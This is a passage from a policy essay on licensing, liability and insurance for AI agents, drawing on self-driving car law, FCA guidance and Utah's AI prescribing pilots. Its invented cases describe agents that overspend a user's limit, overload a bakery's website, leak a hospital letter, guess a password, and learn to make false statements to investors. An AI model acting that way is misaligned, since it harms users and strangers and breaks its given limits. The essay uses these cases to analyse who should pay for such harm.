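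British ministers will be able to do much the same under the Act. After a traffic infraction, they can remove motorways from an authorisation, provided they could have granted the narrower authorisation originally. An agent's regulator could similarly withdraw permission to buy insurance while still allowing the agent to buy groceries, but only if the authorisation had separated the two.

### What a regulator could count for agents

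Driving can be measured in miles, but an agent's work has no natural unit. Buying milk and cancelling a life insurance policy each count as one task, and a task might take four steps or 400. Harm is also harder to detect than a car crash usually is, since a user may not discover a false answer on an insurance form until the insurer rejects a claim years later. There is no obvious human baseline either, because insurers and the police record crashes but not how often people book the wrong train.

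Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's figures are hard to interpret because its software and vehicles constantly change, so older miles may have been driven by a different product. This is a bigger problem for agents, because a provider could replace an agent's model before a regulator had finished examining the old one. Mills (2026) counted more than 20 frontier models released since late 2025, when he began *The Mills Review*, his review of AI in finance for the FCA.

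Researchers have proposed several measures. The closest to a mile of driving is the number of actions an agent takes before a person must intervene, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* would limit. But companies would decide what counts as an action, and the paper notes that they would want a definition that lets their agents do useful work. The paper's limits would vary with the agent's powers, because an action that controls a physical device can do more damage than one that generates a picture.

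*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would require testing before release, tied to standard levels of agency, so that regulators could compare companies and set different limits for different industries. Uniform metrics are still missing, and the paper warns that without them regulators would have only broad categories that might be too strict or too lax.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a score for each use of an AI system, covering its risk, alignment, externality (its effects on other people), control and auditability. Assessing the use as well as the model makes sense, since the same model could run both Nadia's grocery agent and Ben's general one. But if a regulator combined the five parts into one number, excellent record-keeping might offset a serious danger in the score.

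Whatever a regulator measures, it should look at whole tasks, because errors accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

The most practical approach may be a separate measure for each authorised task. For groceries, the measure could be the number of serious errors per 10,000 orders, with a published list of what counts as serious. Results for a shopping agent and an insurance agent would not be comparable, but the regulator would not need to compare them.

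### Financial permission by activity

Britain already requires financial firms to have permission for each regulated activity they carry on, whether their staff or their software does the work.

The FCA applied this approach to agents in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that some personal agents will need authorisation at launch and others may need it as they develop. The question of authorisation arises when an agent moves from giving information to carrying out transactions, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

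*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need permission. The FCA plans to keep assessing services as they change.

This approach suits a general-purpose agent better than approving the whole product. Ben's provider might need permission to arrange loans, but nobody would have to approve the agent's ability to sort photographs. The permission resembles the Act's operator licence more than the authorisation of a car, because it belongs to the firm, does not excuse Ben from anything, and does not certify that the agent behaves as well as a careful person.

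General-purpose software is hard to regulate even under this system. Mills found that about 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that formal routes to redress will not apply. He warned that such tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that he recommended the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use models outside its remit.

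Mills nevertheless considered the existing framework sound. As Freshfields (2026) notes, he did not recommend AI-specific regulation.

### Utah's staged approval of an AI prescriber

Utah goes further by approving a particular AI product for a particular task. Its Office of AI Policy and another state regulator can together relax a rule temporarily so that a company can test a product under supervision. One such pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot runs until October 2027.

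The permission is very narrow. The system can treat only adults and can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists "hard stops", including pregnancy and severe acne, at which the system must block the request or refer the patient to a person.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which physician oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

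The Office of AI Policy describes the stages slightly differently, with two physicians approving each prescription at first and less frequent reviews later. It says a company can move on from the first stage only if, across hundreds of cases, its AI agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a hard stop.

After a critical failure or a severe injury, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. An agent's regulator could copy this by ordering the provider to have trained staff approve each purchase until it had fixed the fault, instead of cutting off Ben's agent in the middle of a task.

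In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. By the same reasoning, a good record of buying groceries should not qualify an agent to buy insurance.

Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure. Nolla says clinicians accepted more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but clinicians can make the same mistakes as the system. They may also approve the AI's answer too readily if they see it before forming their own view, as many people do with an agent's prompts.

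Even narrow permissions have been controversial. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen objected that renewals are not a low-risk administrative job, because a patient's condition may have changed or laboratory tests may be overdue. The law professor Sara Gerke has asked whether Nolla's system also needs federal approval as a medical device, which Utah cannot waive.

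Utah's agreements do not shield companies from liability, and a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. The patient needs no immunity, because someone using an acne cream is unlikely to harm anyone else. The pilots are therefore a useful model for approving an AI system in stages, but not a precedent for excusing its user.

### Who could hold an operator licence

An agent that shops while its owner sleeps would need a counterpart to the Act's licensed operator.

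The obvious candidate for the operator's licence is the provider, if it runs the agent on its own servers. It has the logs, can see when the same error affects thousands of customers and can stop every copy at once. But it would be supervising its own product, and each pause could cost it money. Utah tries to prevent this conflict of interest by writing its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to people. A licence for agents could include a similar term.

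A specialist company would be more independent and could oversee agents from several providers, much as a bus company runs buses from several manufacturers. It would need live access to the logs and the power to pause another company's product, and Ben would have to let a second company see his data. A more limited role, such as auditing, might be easier to start with. In Utah, independent auditors examine anonymised records and stress-test the safeguards without running the service.

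*Law at the Speed of AI* describes another option, Werbach's proposal to register agents under a tiered system modelled on company law. The system would combine liability protection with a bond and a procedure for settling disputes. These measures apply after an agent has departed from its registered purpose, so someone would still have to stop it in time.

Nobody can fill the operator's role if Ben downloads the software and runs it at home. The developer may have no way to see what the agent is doing or switch it off, and Ben could hardly meet the Act's requirements for operators himself. The simplest answer is to treat him like the driver of an ordinary car, who may drive it but has no immunity. He would have to be told this clearly before installing the software, because many people won't know whether a program runs on their own computer or a company's.

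Technical controls might eventually help. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes prototype hardware that can limit how much computing a system does and verify what a chip has run. This would work only if home computers had such hardware. A limit on computing also can't distinguish an agent that orders groceries from one that forges a doctor's letter.

A licence may be easier to enforce at banks and shops. The FCA expects financial firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. It has also asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders. A bank could refuse payments from agents without a registered identity, but it may not be able to tell Ben from an agent that operates his browser.

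### An offence of using an unlicensed agent

The Act makes it a crime to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. Applying the same offence to AI agents would be far too broad, because most errors by a shopping agent cost somebody money, while a driverless car can kill a stranger within seconds.

People would also struggle to know whether they were breaking the law. Anyone can see an empty driver's seat, but a browser or email program might gain an agent in an overnight update. A student might download an agent by following an online tutorial, and a disabled person might depend on one to use a computer at all. The police would have to examine private computers to catch people using agents illegally. A defence for people who didn't know they were breaking the law would help them in court, but they could still be investigated first.

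The offence would be fairer if it applied to companies that supply an agent for a restricted task without permission, or falsely advertise it as authorised. Someone who used an unauthorised agent would lose the immunity but would commit no new crime. Parliament could make an exception by criminalising the knowing use of an unauthorised agent for something dangerous, such as controlling machinery near the public.

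### The case for and against licensing

Supporters of licensing say regulators should not have to wait for harm before acting. *AI Deployment Authorisation* argues that without approval of each use, regulators can only react, insurers cannot price the risk and organisations do not know where they stand legally. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* adds that nobody can assume an agent is safe without testing it, and that standard tests would help hold companies accountable when a system fails. The main attraction for users is knowing whether an agent is authorised to do a task before they delegate it.

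However, customers may read more assurance into a licence than it provides. Utah warns that taking part in its programme is not an endorsement, but customers could easily take it for one. Registration alone provides even less assurance. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's database of high-risk AI systems does not control how a system behaves once it is running, and probably leaves out most agents.

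Narrow approval is also slow. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has eight steps, and most applicants for medical pilots revise their proposals several times. An agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. A provider that wanted permission for 40 tasks might have to produce 40 sets of evidence, and update them when it changed its model.

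Large companies could afford this cost more easily than small ones. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that AI may help newer firms enter the market, while established firms benefit from their data, public trust and access to suppliers. An expensive licence would add to those advantages. Public help could reduce the cost, and the FCA's AI Lab already supports firms developing and testing agents. Nolla's price suggests that a supervised service can still be cheap, at least during a pilot.

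Licensing could be voluntary for low-risk tasks. A manufacturer can sell an ordinary car without seeking authorisation for it to drive itself, and the buyer remains the driver. Similarly, a small firm could sell an unauthorised grocery agent whose users had no immunity, then apply for authorisation once it had enough evidence. If customers valued the immunity, the firm might have to apply sooner than it could afford to. But it could at least start trading and collect that evidence, which a compulsory licence would prevent.

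## What users would need protection from, and who would pay for harm

The user-in-charge's immunity covers criminal offences and penalty charges, so an exact copy for AI agents would not help Ben if his neighbour sued him over the flooded flat. Users of AI agents are less likely than motorists to commit a crime by accident, and their bigger risk is having to pay for something the agent did.

### Crimes a user could commit by accident

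Motorists needed an immunity because they can commit many driving offences without meaning to. If Anna's car does 80 mph where the limit is 70, a prosecutor has to prove the speed but not that she knew about it. A court judges careless driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver, whatever the accused intended. Without section 47, Anna could have been guilty of both offences while legally looking away from the road.

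Most crimes that an agent might involve its user in, however, require the prosecution to prove something about the user's state of mind.

| What Ben's agent does | Possible offence | What the prosecution must prove about Ben's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a buyer that his bicycle has never been in a crash | Fraud | He was dishonest and knew the claim was, or might be, untrue |
| Guesses the password to his sister's shopping account to find a receipt | Unauthorised access to a computer | He intended to gain access and knew he had no permission |
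| Sends his former landlord 200 messages about a deposit | Harassment | He knew, or ought to have known, that this was harassment |
| Orders a cheap torch that turns out to be a stun gun | Possessing a prohibited weapon | He knew he had the item, even if he didn't know what it was |

Ben is innocent of the first two offences if he knew nothing about what the agent was doing, but he could be guilty of harassment if he saw the messages and left the agent running. The stun gun offence is the most like speeding. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who said they had mistaken a stun gun for a torch. An immunity for the agent's conduct still might not help Ben, because the crime is possessing the weapon rather than ordering it.

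The Law Commission describes a similar problem for a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more investors to sign, and nobody checks the messages. It is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but the company may not have known about any particular message. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. That could be difficult if the system had performed well in tests.

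If a prosecutor would struggle to convict that company, Ben is at little risk of conviction over one false sentence about a bicycle. The more likely problem is that nobody is guilty of a crime. The Law Commission doesn't assume that every such gap in criminal liability needs filling, since people also cause harm without committing a crime. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the gap defeats the purpose of the offence.

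Some civil penalties, unlike many criminal offences, apply even to people who didn't know they were breaking the law. A householder in England who takes in a lodger without the right to rent can face a penalty of up to £5,000 for a first breach if they didn't make the required checks, even if they knew nothing about the lodger's immigration status. If an AI agent found the lodger and skipped the checks, its user could face that penalty. The law already lets a landlord pass responsibility for the checks to a letting agent that accepts it in writing. Providers of AI agents could be allowed to accept it in the same way, which would protect users without giving them general immunity.

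Countries differ on the company's criminal liability. Britain excuses the user-in-charge and relies mainly on regulatory sanctions against the company. France also excuses the driver, but a manufacturer can be guilty of unintentionally killing or injuring someone if it was at fault while the car drove itself. In 2021, a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law considered a third approach, based on workplace safety law, that would require specified companies to take reasonably practicable precautions against harm. That approach seems the most useful for agents, because a prosecutor could show that a provider had failed to test for false statements without proving that anyone knew about the lie to Ben's buyer.

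### How the insurer pays first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who is injured or whose property is damaged. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that the user or the manufacturer was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

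The person in the driving seat can claim too. Ordinary motor insurance pays the people a driver injures, but usually not the driver who caused the crash. Under the 2018 Act, Anna could claim for her own injuries if her car hit a wall while driving itself.

The main exceptions are:

- The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate.
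- A policy can exclude or limit payment to an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety.
- If the victim was partly to blame, the insurer pays less.
- The scheme does not cover damage to the car itself, or to property in the insured person's custody.

A pedestrian would still receive compensation if Anna had ignored a critical update, although the insurer might then be able to recover the money from her.

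The scheme is untested because it applies only to vehicles the government has listed, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) noted in February that the government had listed none. The association wants the scheme to cover every vehicle with automated driving features, even if those features were off at the time of the collision. Victims would then not have to argue about who or what was driving.

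### The taskforce's answer for AI

No equivalent scheme exists for other AI systems, so a victim has to rely on general law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how that law applies to harm nobody intended. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it on 7 July 2026. It isn't binding, but courts are likely to consider it.

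The taskforce thinks English law can already deal with most of these claims. If the parties have a contract, it will usually determine who pays. Otherwise the victim will normally have to prove negligence. Freshfields quotes the taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if nobody was at fault, which means the victim bears the loss.

The taskforce expects some developers to be liable, as well as careless users. It thinks courts will hold the developer of a narrow application liable more readily than the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't foresee every use. But it also thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for foreseeable autonomous behaviour. Ben's agent is both general-purpose and autonomous, so his neighbour's lawyer and the provider's lawyer could each cite the taskforce in support of their case. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also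 reports the taskforce's view that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the existing law.

Users may also suffer the loss themselves, and the taskforce says a court can then reduce their damages if they were partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Pinsent Masons gives another example, of a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge. If Nadia saw the £6,000 villa booking while she could still cancel it for free and did nothing, she might recover less from the provider. These examples concern what users can claim for their own losses and do not make them liable to anyone else.

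The victim must also prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without it. This is hard when nobody can explain why an agent acted as it did. A&O Shearman suggests that courts could help by drawing conclusions against a company that failed to keep records, or by accepting simulations that show how the system behaves with different safeguards. If several parties carelessly contributed to one harm, it may be enough to show that each made a material contribution.

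### What the critics dispute

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers was responding to a draft, and the taskforce has since added the point about material contribution. The association's main objection still applies, because a victim can't know in advance whether a court will use any of these methods. A law firm would be taking a large risk by accepting the case, so the victim might not find a lawyer.

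The association gives the example of a smart fridge that catches fire after a software update. The taskforce thought the cause inside the fridge would not matter, because the owner would only have to show that the fridge was defective. The association replies that the manufacturer may blame the maker of an AI chip, probably a foreign company, while the owner has the burnt fridge but no access to the software. It also fears that a court might treat something an AI system has learned as a new cause that frees the developer from liability, leaving a "justice gap".

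A&O Shearman questions the taskforce's comparison between a developer of general-purpose AI and a knife manufacturer, who is not usually liable when a criminal uses the knife. Misuse of a powerful model could do much more widespread damage. The taskforce also thinks a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. The firm notes that this could discourage developers from issuing updates, but thinks other considerations probably outweigh this, because a developer that issued none could be liable for that failure.

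Others want to change the law itself. The Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the taskforce's work but said proving what caused AI harm "needs to be easier", according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the people and organisations that deploy their systems, who are often less able to prevent harm. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

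These criticisms are strongest for small claims, because Ben's neighbour, with a £9,000 repair bill, probably can't pay for the experts and simulations that a hospital with a £5 million loss could.

### Whether software is a product

The neighbour would have an easier claim if the law treated Ben's agent as a defective product, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim from a producer without proving carelessness. EM Law (2025) explains that the Act covers only death, personal injury and damage of more than £275 to private property, and leaves out software. The taskforce agrees that the Act probably applies to AI only inside a physical product. The neighbour could use the Act if a robot flooded the flat, but not if an app did.

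The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) terms of reference call the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose". The commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which runs until 14 January 2027, and expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Its provisional proposals, listed on the project page for the Law Commission's *Product liability* review, include:

- treating software and AI systems as products, even when customers download them;
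- presuming that a product is defective in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, unless the defendant proves otherwise;
- making online marketplaces and some other businesses in the supply chain potentially liable;
- compensating people for data that a product destroys or corrupts.

These changes would help Ben's neighbour a great deal, because the 1987 Act covers harm such as water damage to a home. They would help Nadia less. None of the main proposals would compensate someone just for an agent's overspending, and compensation for destroyed data would not necessarily cover data shown to the wrong person.

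The government would still have to accept the recommendations, and Parliament would have to legislate. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the October Budget promised a consultation next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the commission's review.

### One birthday party and £12,500 of losses

In this invented example, Omar pays for an agent and asks it to organise his friend Grace's 40th birthday party for no more than £1,500. It makes three mistakes:

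- It books a venue for £4,000, which is £2,500 over his limit.
- It checks a busy bakery's order page hundreds of times a second in case a slot opens up. The bakery's website fails for a weekend, and the bakery loses £8,000 in profit.
- It searches Omar's email for Grace's allergies, finds a letter from her hospital and attaches it to the invitation it sends to 60 guests. Suppose a court would award her £2,000 for distress.

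Omar's best claim is against the provider, because he has a contract with it. Consumer law requires a trader to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and Omar's limit was clear. The venue received an ordinary booking and can probably keep the money.

The bakery lost the most and has the weakest claim. Its loss is purely financial, and in English law a negligence claim for such a loss generally requires a special relationship, which the bakery did not have with Omar or the provider. The bakery might argue that the agent accepted the website's terms on Omar's behalf and then broke them. The taskforce's statement offers no guidance on whether this argument could succeed.

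Grace may have a data protection claim against the provider if it had legal duties over the letter and broke them. The exemption for household activities probably protects Omar from such a claim. Grace could also sue him for misuse of private information, but a court would have to decide whether the agent's email counted as his act.

A scheme in which the insurer pays first could help, depending on what it covered. The last column below is based on a scheme broader than the 2018 Act. This broader scheme would pay for financial and data losses without proof of fault, but users would bear the first £500 of their own losses.

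| Loss | Who could claim today | Exact copy of the 2018 Act | Broader scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's £2,500 overspend | Omar, from the provider | £0 | £2,000 to Omar |
| The bakery's £8,000 | Probably nobody, unless the bakery can prove a contract | £0 | £8,000 to the bakery |
| Grace's £2,000 | Grace, from the provider or perhaps from Omar | £0 | £2,000 to Grace |

Much of the harm that AI agents do will be financial. An exact copy of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would not cover it, because Parliament designed the Act for crashes and limited it to injury and property damage.

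The broader scheme would pay £12,000, but the insurer might recover from the provider only the £4,000 it had paid Omar and Grace. If the provider owed the bakery nothing, the bakery would have no claim for the insurer to take over, and the insurer would bear the remaining £8,000 itself. Customers would then pay for the harm through their premiums, and the provider would have less reason to stop its agent from overloading websites. Parliament would therefore have to make providers liable for this kind of loss as well as requiring insurance.

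### Could insurance be compulsory?

A car is easy to insure because it has a registration number, an owner and usually one policy. Omar might use three agents from different companies that all run on the same model. The same agent might also shop for him in the morning and manage his heating at night. A policy could cover Omar, the agent or the provider.

Insuring Omar would be the option closest to motor insurance. Many home insurance policies already cover a householder's liability for injury and property damage, so such a policy might pay for a flood like the one in Ben's case, but it probably wouldn't cover the bakery's loss. Omar would have to buy and understand a separate policy, even though he has little control over the risk.

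It makes more sense for the provider to buy one policy for all its customers and include the cost in the subscription. The provider has the records that an insurer would need and can reduce the premium by improving the product. For example, a spending limit that the agent can't exceed would have prevented Omar's loss.

Insurance would be difficult to price at first. Motor insurers have decades of claims to work from, but an agent's record may be out of date as soon as the provider changes its model. The law is also uncertain, and the Law Commission warns that such uncertainty can make suitable insurance hard to obtain, which can stop projects and leave victims without help. International products would be even harder to price. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents acting for their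 designers or users, which English law currently rules out.

Another problem is that people can invent financial losses. A customer who regrets buying a £3,000 sofa could claim that the agent bought it without permission. An insurer would want to see the log, and might refuse to cover users' own spending. Strangers such as the bakery have a better case for protection, since they did not choose the agent and could not set its limits.

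The greatest difficulty is that one fault can affect many people at once. Suppose a provider has a million customers, and one in a thousand has an insured loss each year, averaging £3,000. The insurer would expect to pay £3 million a year, or £3 per customer. If a faulty update then caused the same loss for 2% of customers in a single weekend, the insurer would owe £60 million, equal to 20 years of expected claims.

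Self-driving cars that share software have this problem too, but a regulator examines them before they go on the road. Insurers could limit what they pay for any single fault, but some victims would then be only partly compensated. The government could also back the insurers, as it does for terrorism insurance through the reinsurer Pool Re. Taxpayers would then carry some of the risk of a commercial product, so ministers would probably want a say in how companies tested it.

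Insurers have so far concentrated on businesses, and they disagree about whether they want this risk. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected, including the cost of resulting legal claims. But from January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses for general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for some policies covering directors and professionals. A requirement to buy insurance would fail if most insurers refused to sell it, or sold policies that excluded the harm the agent was likely to cause.

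Compulsory insurance looks more workable for an agent with a narrow job. An insurer could estimate losses from Nadia's grocery agent, which has a weekly spending limit, much more easily than losses from an agent with full use of a computer. The provider could start with cover for harm to strangers, up to a fixed amount per claim, and add other losses as claims data accumulated.

Some agents would remain uninsured, including software that people download and run at home. Motor insurance has a similar gap, which the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, fills by compensating victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A levy on providers could fund similar compensation for harm done by agents, but careful companies would then help pay for harm done by software they did not make.
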